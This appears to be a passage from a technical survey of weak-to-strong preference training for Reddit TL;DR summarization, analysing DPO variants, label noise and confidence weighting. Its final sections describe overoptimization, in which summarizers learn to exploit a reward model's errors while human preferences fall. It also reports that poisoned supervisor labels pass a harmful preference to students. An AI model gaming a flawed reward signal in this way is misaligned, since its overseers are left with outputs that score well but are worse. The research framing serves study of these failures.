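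Differences of a point or two also appear between tables in the same paper. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 63.5% on harmlessness in the size comparison and 65.3% in another table, a difference almost as large as the total gain from size on TL;DR. Still, accuracy rises with each increase in model size in all three columns, so size probably does help a little. Size is a poor guide to accuracy across model families, since the 125-million-parameter OPT model reached 67.2% on harmlessness, slightly above the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

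More labeled data helps the small model only up to a point. On dialogue, OPT-125M's average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the data to 64.8% with three tenths, then stayed near 65% with half.

Size matters much more when a model is prompted rather than trained to judge summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, prompted to choose between summaries, agreed with human preferences 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% of the time, from smallest to largest. A prompted model must infer from the prompt what makes a summary good, and the paper notes that smaller models may also be more affected by which summary comes first. A trained weak supervisor avoids both problems because it learns the criteria from thousands of examples and scores each summary separately.

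### Which design chooses more accurately

Afzali and colleagues compared the training methods on dialogue, not on summaries. They trained OPT-125M and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmlessness data, helpfulness data and both together. The accuracies below are averages over those six cases:

| Training method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.8% | 3,319 seconds |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 54.9% | 4,978 seconds |
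| Single-number output, Bradley-Terry loss | 64.8% | 2,450 seconds |

They give several reasons for the difference. DPO keeps a model close to its reference, which is useful for a model that writes summaries but unnecessary for one that judges them, and the implicit reward is an indirect way to compare two texts. They also say that the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model on both answers in each pair, but DPO does too, so this cannot explain the difference.

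Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of judge from the same language model with the same data and loss, and found that implicit rewards tend to generalize worse, especially on unfamiliar data, because they depend more on superficial cues from individual tokens. This may be because an implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular words, so training that makes "terrified" more probable in one good summary need not do the same for "scared" in another. The other kind of judge calculates a single number from the model's internal representation of the text, in which the two words may be close.

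The size of the single-number design's advantage is less certain than its direction. On the combined dialogue data, that design scores 63.8%. Afzali and colleagues report 52.1%, barely above chance, for OPT-125M trained with fine-tuning and DPO. Tao and Li, who introduced that method, report 60.6% for the same model and dataset, which would reduce the advantage from nearly 12 points to about 3. Different data splits and training settings could account for some of the discrepancy. The labeling rule may also have differed. Afzali and colleagues give the log-ratio formula in an appendix, but in the main text they describe choosing the answer with the higher probability, which would bring back the bias toward short texts.

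### How labels that are 61% right can teach

Suppose a weak supervisor labels a share $p$ of the pairs correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Let $g$ be the average change that correct labels would make to the student. A wrong label pushes the student the opposite way, so the average change is

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,g=(2p-1)\,g$$

With $p=0.61$, this is $0.22g$, so training pushes the student in the right direction, but only 22% as strongly as with clean labels. The formula is exact at the start of DPO, when the student equals its SFT baseline and every pair has the same weight. Later, the student settles on smaller differences in implicit reward than it would with clean labels. If 61% of the labels on many similar pairs favor the better kind of summary, the loss is lowest when that kind has an implicit reward higher by $\log(0.61/0.39)\approx 0.45$.

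The number of labels matters because random mistakes cancel out. Take 1,000 pairs in which the better summary includes the writer's question and the worse one doesn't. About 610 labels favor including the question and 390 favor omitting it. Chance shifts the 610 by only about 15 in either direction, which is too little to change the majority.

Systematic mistakes do not cancel. Imagine a second weak supervisor that always chooses the longer summary, and suppose the longer summary is the better one in 610 of the same 1,000 pairs. This supervisor is also 61% accurate. But all 1,000 of its labels favor length, while a net 220 favor including the question, so the student mainly learns to write longer summaries. In general, the average change is

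$$p\,g_{\text{right}}-(1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $g_{\text{right}}$ is what correct labels teach on the pairs that the supervisor gets right, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is what they would have taught on the pairs it gets wrong. Random mistakes make the two equal. When they differ, the direction of training changes along with its strength, and more labels from the same supervisor only reinforce the error.

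Gao and colleagues used TL;DR to test how label noise affects training. They sampled eight summaries per post from a 770-million-parameter model, grouped them into pairs, labeled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, and then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained the model on these labels with DPO and measured its GRA. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%. Another 10 points of label error lowered GRA by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

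A weak supervisor that disagrees with 39% of human labels would have a real error rate of about 33% under the consensus calculation above, because some of the disagreements come from noise in the human labels. The curve is flatter at 33% than at 39%, which is near the edge of that steep drop.

If mistakes are random and their rate is known, the loss can correct for them. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces a version that, with error rate $\epsilon$, uses

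$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as given})-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The denominator is again $2p-1$, and dividing by it restores, on average, the strength the training signal lost to flipped labels. The correction assumes that labels are flipped at random, so it cannot remove a preference for length. Afzali and colleagues used this loss with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, far below the rate at which their weak supervisors disagreed with people on TL;DR.

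### Which mistakes weak supervisors make

The most direct evidence on the kind of mistakes a weak labeler makes comes from Tao and Li's experiments on dialogue. OPT-125M labeled pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF and agreed with the human label on 60.6% of them. On a gold reward model, the answer the human preferred scored an average of 2.27 higher than the other answer when OPT-125M agreed with the human, but only 0.36 higher when it disagreed.

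Tao and Li conclude that the weak supervisor mostly errs on pairs of summaries that are close in quality. The averages alone do not prove this, because large differences in opposite directions would also produce a small average. But GPT-4's judgments were less consistent on the pairs where the weak supervisor and the human disagreed, which supports their conclusion. The gold reward model scored the weak supervisor's choice higher than the human's in 44.3% of those pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 46%.

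They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on different selections of the labels. For comparison, they made a second set with the same 60.6% agreement by reversing 39.4% of human labels at random. The table shows the mean gold reward of the student's dialogue answers. Before any fine-tuning, the student scored about 2.2.

| Pairs used for training | Weak supervisor's labels | Randomly reversed labels |
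|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict the human label | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Removing the random errors raised the score by 0.66. Removing the weak supervisor's disagreements changed it by −0.06, which is negligible given the reported variance of 0.12 across five random data splits (a standard deviation of about 0.35). In the bottom row, a student trained only on labels that contradicted human judgments still improved by 1.79 over the untuned model, whereas the student trained only on randomly reversed labels became worse. Some of the 1.79 may come from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO, since a model can learn how to respond even from the less preferred answers. Tao and Li report no score after that step alone for these selections.

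These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared random reversals with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs and found similar harm at the same error rate. The two studies define an error differently, however. Gao and colleagues count departures from the gold reward model, and Tao and Li count departures from human labels, which the gold reward model often rejects. Since the weak and human labels differ on only 39.4% of pairs, the difference in how often they match the gold reward model is

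$$0.394\times(0.557-0.443)\approx 0.045$$

By that standard, the weak labels are only 4.5 points less accurate than the human ones. Random reversal lowers accuracy far more. If the gold reward model agreed with 70% of the human labels, it would agree with about 65% of the weak labels and 54% of the randomly reversed ones. The student may have learned more from the weak labels simply because fewer of them were wrong by the evaluator's standard, regardless of the kind of mistakes they contained.

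No one has repeated these experiments on TL;DR, but the 2020 reward models provide some evidence about summaries, because they agreed with each other more often than with labelers. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, they matched labelers 67.5% and 69.7% of the time. If their disagreements with labelers had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on about 57% of pairs, but Stiennon and colleagues found 79%. Noise in the human labels explains part of the gap, because two good judges will both disagree with the same careless label. Shared biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, may explain the rest.

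## Training a strong summarizer on a weak model's preference labels

Two studies have used a small model's preference labels to train large models to write TL;DR summaries, and their results conflict. Tao and Li found that the large models wrote better summaries when trained on the small model's labels than on human ones. When Afzali and colleagues repeated the method, one family of large models gained nothing from it on average, and another did about as well as with human labels. Both families did better when training gave more weight to the summary pairs on which the small model was confident.

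### The original experiment

Tao and Li split 92,000 TL;DR pairs in half. OPT-125M learned from the human labels on one half and then labeled the other half. The students were four larger OPT models, with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The largest was about 100 times the size of OPT-125M.

Each student learned in two steps:

1. It imitated the 46,000 summaries that OPT-125M had chosen, in one pass of supervised fine-tuning that updated all of its parameters.
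2. It went through the 46,000 pairs once with DPO, using OPT-125M's labels. This step updated only a small set of added parameters, a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

The human-label model went through the same steps on the same pairs of summaries, but with the human labels. Any difference between the models must therefore come from the labels or from chance.

The trained models then summarized test posts, and a gold reward model scored the summaries. At all four sizes, models trained on weak labels scored higher on average than models trained on human labels. The paper's text does not include the size of the difference.

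The dialogue experiments in the same paper give some idea of how large such a lead can be. They include two more small supervisors and Mistral-7B, a student from another model family. The table shows mean gold rewards.

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B student | Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

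For the smaller student, the lead of weak labels over human labels could be due to chance. Over five random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 with human labels. The scores varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23 if the runs are treated as independent. The lead for Mistral-7B is larger, but the paper reports no repeated runs for it. When GPT-4 compared weak-label and human-label models on 100 dialogue prompts, the win rate was close to 50% for all five students tested.

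Larger supervisors did not help much. On dialogue, OPT-1.3B did about equally well with labels from OPT-125M, a second OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained for the task, were sometimes worse than those from OPT-125M. Human labels on a sixteenth of the data, roughly 6,000 pairs, were enough to train a supervisor whose student came close to the model trained on human labels.

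It is also unclear which of the two training steps produced the lead on TL;DR. On dialogue, the untuned OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2. DPO alone raised this to 3.83 with weak labels, and fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it to 4.84, so fine-tuning on the chosen answers contributed a lot. For DPO on TL;DR, Tao and Li used a tenth of the learning rate they had used for dialogue and set $\beta$ to 0.5 instead of 0.1, which keeps the student closer to its SFT baseline. The weak-label model may therefore have been ahead before DPO began, because OPT-125M had picked better summaries to imitate. The SFT baselines' scores would settle this, but the paper does not report them.

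### The rerun

Afzali and colleagues trained the same four OPT students on labels from OPT-125M and four Qwen2.5 students on labels from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows gold reward accuracy (GRA) on TL;DR, where 50 means no improvement over the SFT baseline.

| Student | Human labels | WS-DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.7 | 44.7 | 59.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.6 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
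| OPT-6.7B | 57.5 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| OPT-13B | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| **OPT average** | **55.2** | **50.0** | **58.2** |
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.8 | 53.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen-3B | 55.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| **Qwen average** | **58.1** | **58.7** | **63.4** |

WS-DPO, Tao and Li's method, gave the OPT students an average GRA of 50.0. The smallest student lost to its own baseline more often than it won. Human labels did better than WS-DPO at all four OPT sizes, the reverse of the original finding. With Qwen students, human labels and the weak model's labels gave nearly equal results, and neither was ahead at every size.

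### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, since Tao and Li compare final scores and GRA depends on each model's own baseline. In an invented example, fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's choices gives a baseline that scores 2.4, and DPO leaves it at 2.4. Fine-tuning on human choices gives a baseline of 2.1, and DPO raises it to 2.3. The weak-label model has the higher final score, but its GRA is about 50, and the human-label model's is probably higher. Both published results would then be correct. Testing this explanation would require the scores of all four models on the same posts, which neither paper reports.

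The supervisor's labels may also have been worse in the rerun. In Afzali and colleagues' dialogue tests, small models trained by Tao and Li's method agreed with people only 54.9% of the time on average. If OPT-125M did equally badly on TL;DR, its labels were only slightly better than chance, and one would expect a GRA around 50.

The Qwen results complicate that explanation. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained in the same way, agreed with people on only 52.6% of the combined dialogue pairs. By the $2p-1$ rule, such labels carry about 5% of the strength of clean ones. Yet the 14-billion-parameter student trained on Qwen's dialogue labels had a GRA of 81.4, compared with 78.8 when trained on human labels. Either the accuracy figures do not describe the labels the student received, or much of the GRA did not depend on the labels being right. Training a student on random labels would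 help distinguish these possibilities, but neither weak-to-strong paper includes that test.

Several training settings differed as well:

| | Tao and Li | Afzali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs used to train the supervisor | 50% | 30% |
| Passes of supervised fine-tuning (student) | 1 | 3 |
| Passes of DPO (student) | 1 | 5 |
| Parameters updated in fine-tuning (student) | all | small added set (LoRA) |
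| Sampling temperature when writing | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The number of training passes over the labels could matter most. In a single pass, the student trains on each label once, and random mistakes largely cancel out. Over five passes, it can start to memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones. This would do more harm to a student trained on the set of labels with more mistakes. Neither study varies the number of passes.

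Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A higher temperature produces more varied summaries but also more bad ones, and this extra noise can push GRA toward 50. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their final evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures. Training the supervisor on a smaller share of the pairs probably matters less, since on dialogue OPT-125M labeled about as accurately after training on 30% of the data as after training on 50%.

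Chance is harder to rule out because each TL;DR result comes from a single training run. For OPT-13B, the human-label model led WS-DPO by 3.5 points, while the standard deviations across three parts of the test set were 3.5 and 2.4 points. WS-DPO's deficit at all four OPT sizes looks more convincing, but the four students share one OPT-125M supervisor. If that supervisor happened to turn out badly, all four would do worse. The four wins in the original experiment have the same limitation.

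Training each family's students on the other family's labels would show whether the OPT students or the OPT labels were at fault. Afzali and colleagues tried such a swap on dialogue but not on TL;DR. Qwen-14B trained on OPT-125M's labels had an average GRA of 66.7 over three test sets, the same as with human labels. This suggests that OPT-125M's labels were good enough for a capable student, at least on dialogue.

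### Weighting pairs by confidence

CW-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the supervisor's confidence. Let $m$ be the margin, the difference between the supervisor's scores for the chosen and rejected summaries. The weight of the pair is

$$C=2\,\big(\sigma(m)-0.5\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(m)$ is the probability $p$ that a person would agree with the label, so $C=2p-1$. Random labeling mistakes weaken training by this same factor. The weight is 0 when $p=0.5$, where a pair provides no training signal on average, and rises to 1 when the label is certain.

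Afzali and colleagues compared this formula to three alternatives, using a Qwen supervisor and student. The table shows the weight each would assign at three margins and the average GRA on dialogue.

| Weight | $m=0.1$ | $m=0.8$ | $m=3$ | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2(\sigma(m)-0.5)$ | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 72.7 |
| $\sigma(m)$ | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 69.4 |
| $\min(m,1)$ | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 68.4 |
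| $\min(0.2m,1)$ | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 70.1 |

With the chosen formula, a pair with a margin of 3 counts about 18 times as much as a pair with a margin of 0.1. With $\sigma(m)$ alone, it counts less than twice as much, so pairs with small margins keep much of their influence. This may explain the lower GRA in the second row, but not in the third, where a margin of 3 still counts ten times as much as a margin of 0.1. The differences could also be due to chance, since the results come from single runs.

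The weight also works with losses other than DPO's. To write them compactly, let

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

This measures how far training has moved the student toward the chosen summary and away from the rejected one. The three weighted losses are averages of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{CW-DPO:}\quad & C\cdot\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big]\\
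\text{CW-IPO:}\quad & C\cdot\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\\
\text{CW-rDPO:}\quad & C\cdot\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)+\epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\epsilon}
\end{aligned}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so the student can always reduce it by favoring the chosen summary more strongly. IPO (identity preference optimization) instead sets a target for $h$. With $\beta=0.5$ the target is 1, so the odds of the chosen summary over the rejected one should rise by a factor of about 2.7. The paper prints the IPO loss with a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimizing it would drive $h$ away from the target. The third loss, rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* and corrects for random label errors, with $\epsilon$ as the assumed error rate.

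With a single pair, the weight changes how fast the student learns but not what it finally learns. With many pairs, the weights affect the result because all pairs update the same parameters. If a confident label favors a summary that includes the writer's question and a doubtful label favors one that leaves it out, the confident label has more influence on the student.

Soft labels also use confidence, by training the student to prefer the chosen summary with probability $p$ instead of with certainty. At the start of DPO, when $h=0$, soft labels and confidence weights push the student equally hard, in proportion to $2p-1$. Soft labels later stop pushing once the student's preference reaches $p$, and push it back down if it goes higher. Under CW-DPO, a 52% preference keeps pushing the student toward certainty, slowly, but the effect can build up over five passes through the data. Neither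 paper tests soft labels.

Confidence weights are reliable only if the supervisor's confidence is well calibrated. If a supervisor agrees with people on 61% of pairs and its probabilities are accurate, its average weight should be about $2\times0.61-1=0.22$. Afzali and colleagues call their score well calibrated but do not compare confidence with accuracy. They show four dialogue pairs, which they describe as randomly selected, on which the supervisor contradicted the human label with high confidence. One has a weight of 0.9999 and another 0.9995. A calibrated supervisor would contradict the human label on about one in 20,000 pairs at the first weight and one in 4,000 at the second, so finding two such errors in a sample of four suggests overconfidence.

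Low weights can help by reducing the influence of uninformative labels. In one low-confidence dialogue example, both answers are printed as "You're welcome." but the human label prefers one of them. The supervisor's weight for that pair is 0.03, so training almost ignores it.

### Results with confidence weights

On TL;DR, CW-DPO averaged a GRA of 58.2 with OPT students and 63.4 with Qwen students. It scored higher than WS-DPO at every size in both families, and higher than training on human labels at every size except OPT-13B. For the largest student in each family, Afzali and colleagues also tried the other two losses and added GPT-4 as a judge. Each cell below gives the results for human labels, unweighted weak labels and confidence-weighted labels, in that order.

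| Student and loss | GRA | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 57.0 / 53.5 / 56.6 | 55.7 / 52.8 / 52.8 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 53.3 / 49.7 / 54.6 | 59.5 / 53.4 / 63.2 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 54.2 / 47.7 / 61.4 | 56.6 / 54.5 / 61.0 |
| Qwen-14B, DPO | 64.2 / 64.8 / 66.0 | 80.8 / 81.8 / 86.5 |
| Qwen-14B, IPO | 61.8 / 62.8 / 64.2 | 80.3 / 74.6 / 84.6 |
| Qwen-14B, rDPO | 67.0 / 66.4 / 68.8 | 77.6 / 85.9 / 83.9 |

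Confidence-weighted labels beat human labels in five of the six rows under both evaluators. The exception is OPT-13B with DPO, where weighted and unweighted labels had the same GPT-4 win rate, 2.9 points below human labels. For Qwen-14B with rDPO, the GPT-4 win rate was 2 points higher with unweighted labels than with weighted ones. Many of the differences are small compared with the noise in single runs, but the direction is fairly consistent. Unweighted weak labels beat human labels in only two of the six rows under either evaluator.

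CW-DPO's advantage over WS-DPO cannot be attributed to the weights alone, because CW-DPO also uses a differently trained supervisor. This type of supervisor outputs a single score and agreed with people far more often on dialogue. No experiment on TL;DR combines its labels with unweighted DPO, but one result suggests that the supervisor matters. When the researchers kept the weights but used a supervisor that reads both summaries at once, Qwen-7B's GRA was 62.2, about halfway between WS-DPO's 60.1 and CW-DPO's 64.4.

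The best evidence that confidence itself matters comes from a dialogue experiment that kept the supervisor fixed and discarded its less confident labels. Training on only the most confident 30% of pairs, rather than all of them, raised the average GRA from 66.7 to 70.0 for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8 to 66.9 for Qwen-7B. Gao and colleagues also found that filtering by confidence helped against some types of noise. Raising $\beta$ generally did not help, and on TL;DR it sometimes made the student worse.

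Afzali and colleagues report that CW-DPO beats even the best filter, but this comparison is less secure. The human-label model for Qwen-7B had a GRA of 61.8 on the combined dialogue data in the filtering experiment, but what appears to be the same model had 71.1 in the main results. For OPT-1.3B, the figures are 64.4 and 71.5. If the filtering runs used settings that lowered every score, part of CW-DPO's lead over filtering comes from those settings. The TL;DR results also contain a discrepancy, as Qwen-3B trained with CW-DPO has a GRA of 62.7 in one table and 56.6 in another, and the lower figure is identical to OPT-13B's. The code could help resolve these discrepancies, but the project page lists it as coming soon.

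#### Comparisons with all the human labels

In the main results, the human-label model trains only on the 70% of pairs that the weak supervisor labeled. Someone who already had human labels for every pair would use them all. Afzali and colleagues made this comparison on TL;DR for two students:

| Student | Human labels on 70% | Human labels on 100% | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
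| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-DPO performed better with human labels on only 30% of the pairs. Its 5.3-point lead with OPT-1.3B is substantial. Its 1-point lead with Qwen-7B is too small to interpret, although the Qwen-7B student also won the direct comparison with a model trained on human labels.

Someone with a limited budget could instead skip the weak supervisor and train the student directly on the few human labels available. On dialogue, CW-DPO beat this approach at every split tested. The paper does not report the same test for summaries, so it is unclear whether a weak supervisor is worth the extra work there.

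#### Larger students

The advantage over human labels shrinks as the student models get larger. In the Qwen family it falls from 8.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 at 14 billion, and in the OPT family from 5.8 points at the smallest size to −0.4 at the largest. This matters for weak-to-strong training, which is meant for students far more capable than their supervisors.

In the Qwen results, the gap closes as students get larger because the human-label model improves faster. Its GRA rises by 12.4 points from the smallest student to the largest, compared with 5.7 for CW-DPO. Larger students have better baselines and so less room to improve, but this does not explain the results well, because GRA rises with size for all three kinds of label. A larger student may be better at finding the common pattern in noisy human labels, and so gain less from a supervisor that has already smoothed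 them. The weak supervisor's systematic mistakes may also matter more once the student is good enough to learn finer distinctions.

### The role of the candidate summaries

OPT-125M only chose between summaries written by Reddit users and larger models, so its own writing ability does not limit the quality of the training text, though the quality of those summaries might.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen texts largely determine how well DPO works. In their experiments, better chosen texts consistently improved the trained model, while changes in the quality of the rejected texts made little difference. They also derive the distribution that minimizes DPO's loss, assuming that chosen and rejected texts are drawn independently:

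$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

The student produces more of whatever is commoner among the chosen texts than among the rejected ones. Suppose that half of the SFT baseline's summaries include the writer's question, as do half of the rejected summaries and 61% of the chosen ones. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives a student that includes the question 61% of the time, exactly as often as the chosen summaries do. With $\beta=0.5$, the value in both TL;DR studies, the odds are squared:

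$$\left(\frac{0.61/0.50}{0.39/0.50}\right)^2\approx 2.45,\qquad \frac{2.45}{1+2.45}\approx 0.71$$

The student now includes the question 71% of the time, more often than the texts it learned from do. DPO can therefore exaggerate both good and bad tendencies in the chosen summaries.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO does not raise the probability of an excellent text that is missing from the data. This can hold exactly only if each text's probability changes independently of the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all texts, so training on one summary also changes the probability of similar ones. Experiments are needed to measure how far this moves a student beyond its training data.

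Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that pairs of answers from models weaker than the student can improve the student somewhat. They trained the student either to imitate the better answer in each pair or to prefer it, using DPO. They averaged the scores over eight general benchmarks, none of which tests summarization.

| Student | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
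|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the students to imitate the weaker models' answers made them worse, bringing them closer to the weaker models' level, while DPO on the same answers improved them slightly. The proposed explanation is that the difference between two mediocre answers can show the direction of improvement, even if neither is as good as what the student already writes. In the larger experiments, however, DPO helped only when the chosen answers were not much worse than the student's own.

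A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how far a student can go in such a direction. The researchers trained a model to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the model averaged 1.1.

Something similar may happen with length in TL;DR summaries. The candidates in the 2020 comparisons were written for a task with a 48-token limit, yet one of the CW-DPO students wrote a summary of about 100 words. If the weak supervisor tends to choose the longer summary, DPO could teach the student to write summaries longer than any in the data. The prompt or the student's earlier training could also explain the long summary. Afzali and colleagues do not report average lengths.

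The imitation results are also relevant to the fine-tuning step that both TL;DR studies use before DPO. Many of the candidates were probably better than OPT-1.3B's own summaries, and on dialogue the fine-tuning step clearly helped that model. Qwen-14B is much newer and larger than any model that wrote the candidates, so imitating those summaries may have made its own worse. If so, some of the later gain from DPO only reverses the harm from fine-tuning. Scoring Qwen-14B before any of this training would test this.

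Results on dialogue suggest that the candidate answers do not set a firm limit on how well the trained model can do. The answers that OPT-125M chose had an average gold reward of 5.63. After training, OPT-1.3B scored 4.84, but Mistral-7B reached 7.90 on test prompts. Mistral-7B may already have been able to write such answers, and training may have brought out that ability or at least not suppressed it. Tao and Li do not report its score before training.

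The other result comes from TL;DR itself, although with human labels. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model received the top overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for a supervised model of the same size. Its reward model was trained only on comparisons of summaries written by people or less capable models. The result may not carry over to a student trained with DPO on fixed pairs, because the human-feedback model used reinforcement learning, which scored new summaries it wrote during training, and the DPO student gets no feedback on its own writing.

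### Resemblance between student and supervisor

Tao and Li's dialogue test measured how similar each model's answers were to the human-chosen ones. The student's similarity scores correlated more closely with those of the model trained on human labels ($R^2=0.58$) than with those of its supervisor, OPT-125M after DPO training ($R^2=0.49$). Tao and Li conclude that the student goes beyond imitating its weaker supervisor. But a student could word its answers quite differently from its supervisor and still inherit the supervisor's mistakes.

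The test is too indirect to support much of that conclusion. It compares each model's answer with a human choice, never directly with the other model's answer. The student and the human-label model started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same texts, so they would probably resemble each other more than either resembles OPT-125M, whatever the labels. Some prompts also have predictable answers, and every model comes close to the human choice on these, which raises both correlations. The test also lacks a comparison between the human-label model and OPT-125M. If that $R^2$ were also about 0.49, the student would be no more like its supervisor than a model that never saw the supervisor's labels. A value well below 0.49 would suggest that the student had picked up something from its supervisor.

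Other dialogue experiments show more directly that the student learns its supervisor's biases. Afzali and colleagues trained weak supervisors on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness labels, then had each one label the same balanced set of pairs, so that only the supervisor's preferences varied. Compared with an even mixture, training the supervisor on 80% harmlessness data raised the WS-DPO student's GRA by 2.2 points on harmlessness and lowered it by 4.1 on helpfulness. With CW-DPO, the changes were +1.1 and −3.1.

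Deliberately corrupted labels had a similar effect. The researchers added harmful answers, marked as preferred, to the supervisor's training data. As the share of these answers rose from 5% to 20%, the student's GRA on harmlessness fell from 70.1 to 62.2 with WS-DPO and from 69.3 to 65.1 with CW-DPO. Confidence weights reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because a supervisor that has learned a bad preference can be confident about it. On TL;DR, a supervisor that had learned to favor long summaries would give high weights to many of the pairs it mislabeled because of length.

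## Using a weak reward model while the strong model generates its own summaries

In online training, the student writes new summaries throughout training and the weak supervisor scores them, whereas in offline training the supervisor judges only summaries that already exist. Online training gives the student feedback on its own writing and lets it try out summaries better than any in the dataset. But the supervisor has to judge summaries that keep changing as the student trains, and its mistakes affect what the student writes next.

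### The online loop

Online DPO, the version that Afzali and colleagues tested, needs posts but no ready-made summaries. It repeats four steps:

1. The student writes two summaries of a post.
2. The weak supervisor scores both, and the higher score decides which one counts as preferred.
3. A DPO update trains the student on the labeled pair.
4. The updated student writes the next pair.

PPO follows a similar loop but uses the score itself, so the size of the lead matters too.

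Two summaries from the same strong model are often close in quality, so they are harder to judge than most pairs in a fixed dataset.

The supervisor's mistakes can also spread. Suppose it always prefers a summary that ends with "What should I do?", even when the writer isn't asking for advice. If a share $s$ of the student's summaries end that way, the chance that exactly one summary in a pair does so is

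$$2s(1-s)$$

When $s=0.02$, about 4% of pairs are affected. In a fixed dataset, that share stays the same. In online training, training on each affected pair makes the ending more common, so the share rises to 32% when $s=0.2$ and 50% when $s=0.5$.

The exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective shows how far this can go. If the supervisor's score is the score a summary deserves, $q$, plus an error $e$, the best student for that score satisfies

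$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{e(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta=0.5$, overrating a summary by 3 multiplies its odds by $e^{6}$, or about 400. If all other summaries had equal scores, a kind of summary that the SFT baseline writes once in 1,000 attempts would then make up 29% of the student's output. Offline training can exaggerate only the scoring mistakes that appear in the existing pairs, while online training can also exaggerate mistakes on new summaries the student generates.

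### Overoptimization in the 2020 experiments

Stiennon and colleagues showed the problem on TL;DR. They trained summarizers with PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, varying only the weight of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared their summaries with the reference summaries.

When a heavy penalty kept optimization light, the summaries improved. With lighter penalties, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, its predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences.

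One of the most heavily optimized models had a KL divergence of about 250 from its baseline. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 per token, which means that the model made each token it chose roughly 180 times as probable as the baseline did (as a geometric average). By comparison, picking the best of 512 baseline summaries gives a divergence of at most

$$\log 512-\frac{511}{512}\approx 5.2$$

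for the whole summary. Best-of-N selection can also reward a scorer's mistakes, but it can only choose among texts that the baseline already writes.

Part of the reason is that the reward models agreed with labelers less often on the trained summarizer's output than on the supervised model's, although some of that drop occurred because the summaries being compared were closer in quality.

The KL penalty limits the drift and also discourages the summarizer from settling on a single kind of output. As another safeguard, the researchers collected human comparisons that included summaries from the current model, then retrained the reward model on all the labels gathered so far. Each new batch of labels could therefore reveal flaws in the reward model that the summarizer had learned to exploit.

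Fresh labels help only if the labelers judge summaries by the qualities the researchers care about. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the 2019 OpenAI project collected feedback online, as the model trained, and ended up with a summarizer that mostly copied from the post. The project's labelers preferred copied text and often disagreed with the researchers.

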